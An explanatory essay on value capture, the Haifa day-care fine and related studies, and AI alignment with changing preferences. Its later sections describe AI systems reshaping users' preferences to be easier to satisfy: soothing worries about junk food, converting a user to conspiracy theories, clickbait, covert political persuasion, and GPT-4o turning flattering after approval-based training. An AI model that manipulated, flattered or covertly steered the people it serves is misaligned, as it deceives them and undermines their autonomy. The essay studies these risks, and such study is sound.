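In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) tells of two travellers in Europe who turned down the opera because it involved too few steps. Their fitness trackers counted only steps, and this shaped their choice even though they had not decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship.

In Nguyen's account, value capture begins with a person or group whose values are subtle or still developing. They encounter a simplified version of those values in their surroundings, often a number, and it comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their own case. Someone who counts steps to get fitter, and occasionally checks whether the counting is helping, has not been captured. Capture can be hard to notice. An academic may still say that she values understanding while judging each of her articles by its citations.

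Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, they pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about which one suited them. Afterwards, the rankings dominated most applicants' choices. Some applicants had a practical reason, since employers also read the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that most seemed to care about rank for its own sake. Governments likewise worked to climb the United Nations' Human Development Index, although no concrete reward depended on their rank.

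Nguyen's argument that capture does harm has five steps.

1. People live better when their values fit their own personality and circumstances.
2. They find that fit by pursuing a goal, noticing whether it leaves them engaged or bored, and adjusting it. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb ever harder rock faces, and happy after switching to elegant ones.
3. Institutions need measures that mean the same everywhere, so that distant officials can compare and add them. Such measures leave out local detail, and individuals cannot adjust them.
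4. A captured person adopts the measure as it stands.
5. That person therefore loses the adjustment that would have made the goal fit.

The argument applies even to people who willingly let a metric capture their values, and it would still apply if the metric were better. England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, which made it a fairer unit than the acre for sharing out land, but only locals could say how large a hide was in a particular valley.

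The second step looks the most doubtful. People can adjust their goals towards whatever is comfortable, and someone who exercises only because of a step counter may be better off captured. Nguyen accepts that capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. Shared measures also help people act together, for example to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates. When Nguyen's colleagues defended their university's humanities departments against budget cuts, they chose numerical targets for posts and diversity. They left out creativity because nobody could track it, but without definite demands they would have had little to present to the administration. Neth makes a similar point in reply to Nguyen, that proxies let people decide when the true value is too complicated to measure. Nguyen's answer is "value federalism", with common targets for problems like climate change and personal or local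 ones for matters like music and family life.

Capture weakens Neth's remedy, which was to pursue a proxy until things get worse and then stop. A university department that has come to care only about how many papers it publishes will not notice that its research has become less original.

### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late, which was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. The money went to the owner, not the teacher who waited. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

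| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two kinds of explanation, one of which concerns social norms. On this account, parents had seen the teacher's wait as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They continued to see it that way after the fine ended, which Gneezy and Rustichini summarise as "once a commodity, always a commodity". Suppose guilt had made lateness feel as bad as losing $5. Replacing the guilt with a $3 fine would weaken the deterrent, and removing the fine would leave no deterrent unless the guilt returned.

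The other explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract had no clause about lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. They learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after the fine ended. In that case, the fine changed their beliefs but not their values. Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

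Another of their experiments gives the norm explanation some support. Everyone received a flat fee for taking an IQ test, and people who also received a tiny payment for each correct answer did worse than those who received only the fee. The participants had no hidden punishment to learn about, although the tiny payment may have suggested that the answers didn't matter much.

### When payment displaces other motives

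Fines for late parents do not always backfire. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that introduced a fine in 2013 at its 32 after-school centres. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and explained the fine by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

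This result fits both explanations of the Haifa study. Talking about the staff may have preserved parents' guilt, and parents knew from the threat of exclusion that worse could follow. The town introduced these measures together, so nobody can tell which one mattered. Lateness was also already rare there, at about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with roughly 5% in Haifa, so the fine may have fallen mainly on families who felt little guilt. The mayor complained, for example, about a parent who went shopping, arrived an hour late and did not apologise.

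In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues gave online participants a written version of the day-care situation. Fines reduced the lateness participants expected, and the researchers saw no shift in moral attitudes. But people may imagine responding more sensibly than they would on a busy afternoon.

Other studies that Deschamps and Pénin review suggest when displacement is likely. Students offered less blood for a moderate payment than for none, but offered more when the payment was larger. Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered compensation. In laboratory games, penalties reduced cooperation most when players had trusted each other beforehand. A reward that people take as recognition, however, can strengthen their motives. Displacement therefore seems most likely when goodwill is already strong and the payment is small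 and suggests distrust.

### Goods that may change when priced

Some philosophers object to certain prices even when they work as intended. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child. She argued that buying and selling a good means treating it as a thing to use, which can degrade a good that calls for respect or love. Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), calls this corruption and distinguishes it from the objection that markets are unfair to the poor. Equal incomes would remove much of the unfairness but not the corruption, because a paid companion would still not be a friend.

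Economists have replied that a market only adds an option. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1972 why a market for blood should make giving blood less generous, since donors remain free to give. If payment puts donors off, economists can include that effect when they decide how much to pay. The Asnières case suggests that careful design can sometimes avoid the problem. The Haifa case counts against the claim that a market only adds an option, because withdrawing the fine did not restore the old arrangement.

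Anderson's and Sandel's claim does not depend entirely on such results, because paying for blood could leave the supply unchanged and still make giving it mean less. The economists' reply is persuasive for blood, where a patient's need for a transfusion surely outweighs the donor's motive, but it is much weaker for friendship, where the motive is most of what people want. An AI system that set prices for favours could easily miss this kind of loss, because the goodwill those prices displaced never had a price.

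### AI that makes preferences easier to satisfy

An AI system can influence people more directly, through what it shows and tells them. If its objective is to satisfy their preferences, it can give them what they want or lead them to want something easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead learn to soothe her worries about health, so that she eats badly but feels content.

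Most alignment methods represent a person with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state, θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The AI still maximises a sum of rewards over time, but the designer has to choose which θ's reward function to use at each step.

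Suppose each step is scored by the person's θ at that step, meaning the values they hold at the time. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he now rates at −100. After the first one wins him over, he rates each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him one at each of H steps scores −100 + 100(H − 1), which is positive whenever H is more than 2. Over ten steps, the AI gains 800 points by turning Bob into someone he did not want to become. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of models in which the change is permanent. They show that if the changed person can give higher average scores than the original one ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change.

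Planning less far ahead helps with Bob but not with clickbait, which pleases people immediately and disappoints them later. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

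| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The current self at each step | Rewards turning people into selves that are easier to please |
| The final self | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving |
| The initial self | Can lock in old preferences or make the later self miserable |
| The selves that would have developed without the AI | Ignores improvements that the AI could help people make |
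| The current self, if the AI leaves the development of preferences unchanged | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| The current self, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| One "correct" self | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible self, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

Using a person's initial preferences as the objective does not remove the AI's incentive to influence that person. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he starts and dislikes it.

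We cannot tell from the scores alone which self has the better claim. A man who dreads water but would love swimming once he had learned could have the same scores as Bob. Most people would want the AI to encourage the swimmer and leave Bob alone, yet any formula that uses only these scores must treat the two alike. Treating them differently requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate, and Bob's view on that would also change with his conversion. Economists face the same difficulty with Perrier's autonomy externalities, which can change people's preferences.

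One could ask people in advance how they would like to change, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform a person's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on her argument and notes that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to future selves. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. They want designers to govern how AI changes preferences, partly by requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection. This requirement would rule out crude manipulation, but Bob might sincerely endorse his new values once he had been converted to them.

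Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of whose preferences count. An AI assistant may need only the same rough judgement to be acceptable.

### How far AI moves opinions

How much this matters depends on how strongly AI can influence people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In such experiments, however, researchers arrange the persuasive message, whereas ordinary users choose their own topics.

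Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. After a month, some participants' chatbots began to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the margin of error included zero. Other participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved support by 21 points.

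The covert arguments came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to receive them never did, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Their rarity explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive one was 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short, and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60% of the initial shift remained three weeks later.

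Covert persuasion also had a commercial drawback. Participants who received it rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that attempts to influence users were the most disliked trait, with 18% of respondents opposing them.

These results are more reassuring about a company that secretly instructs a chatbot to promote a policy than about Alice's assistant. Velez and colleagues' chatbot followed one restrained instruction on a topic that people seldom raised, whereas a system trained on satisfaction could learn from millions of users which kinds of reassurance work. It could also influence people on subjects they raise themselves, such as food, money or a quarrel with a friend. GPT-4o became flattering after an OpenAI update trained partly on users' approval, without any instruction to persuade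 anyone.
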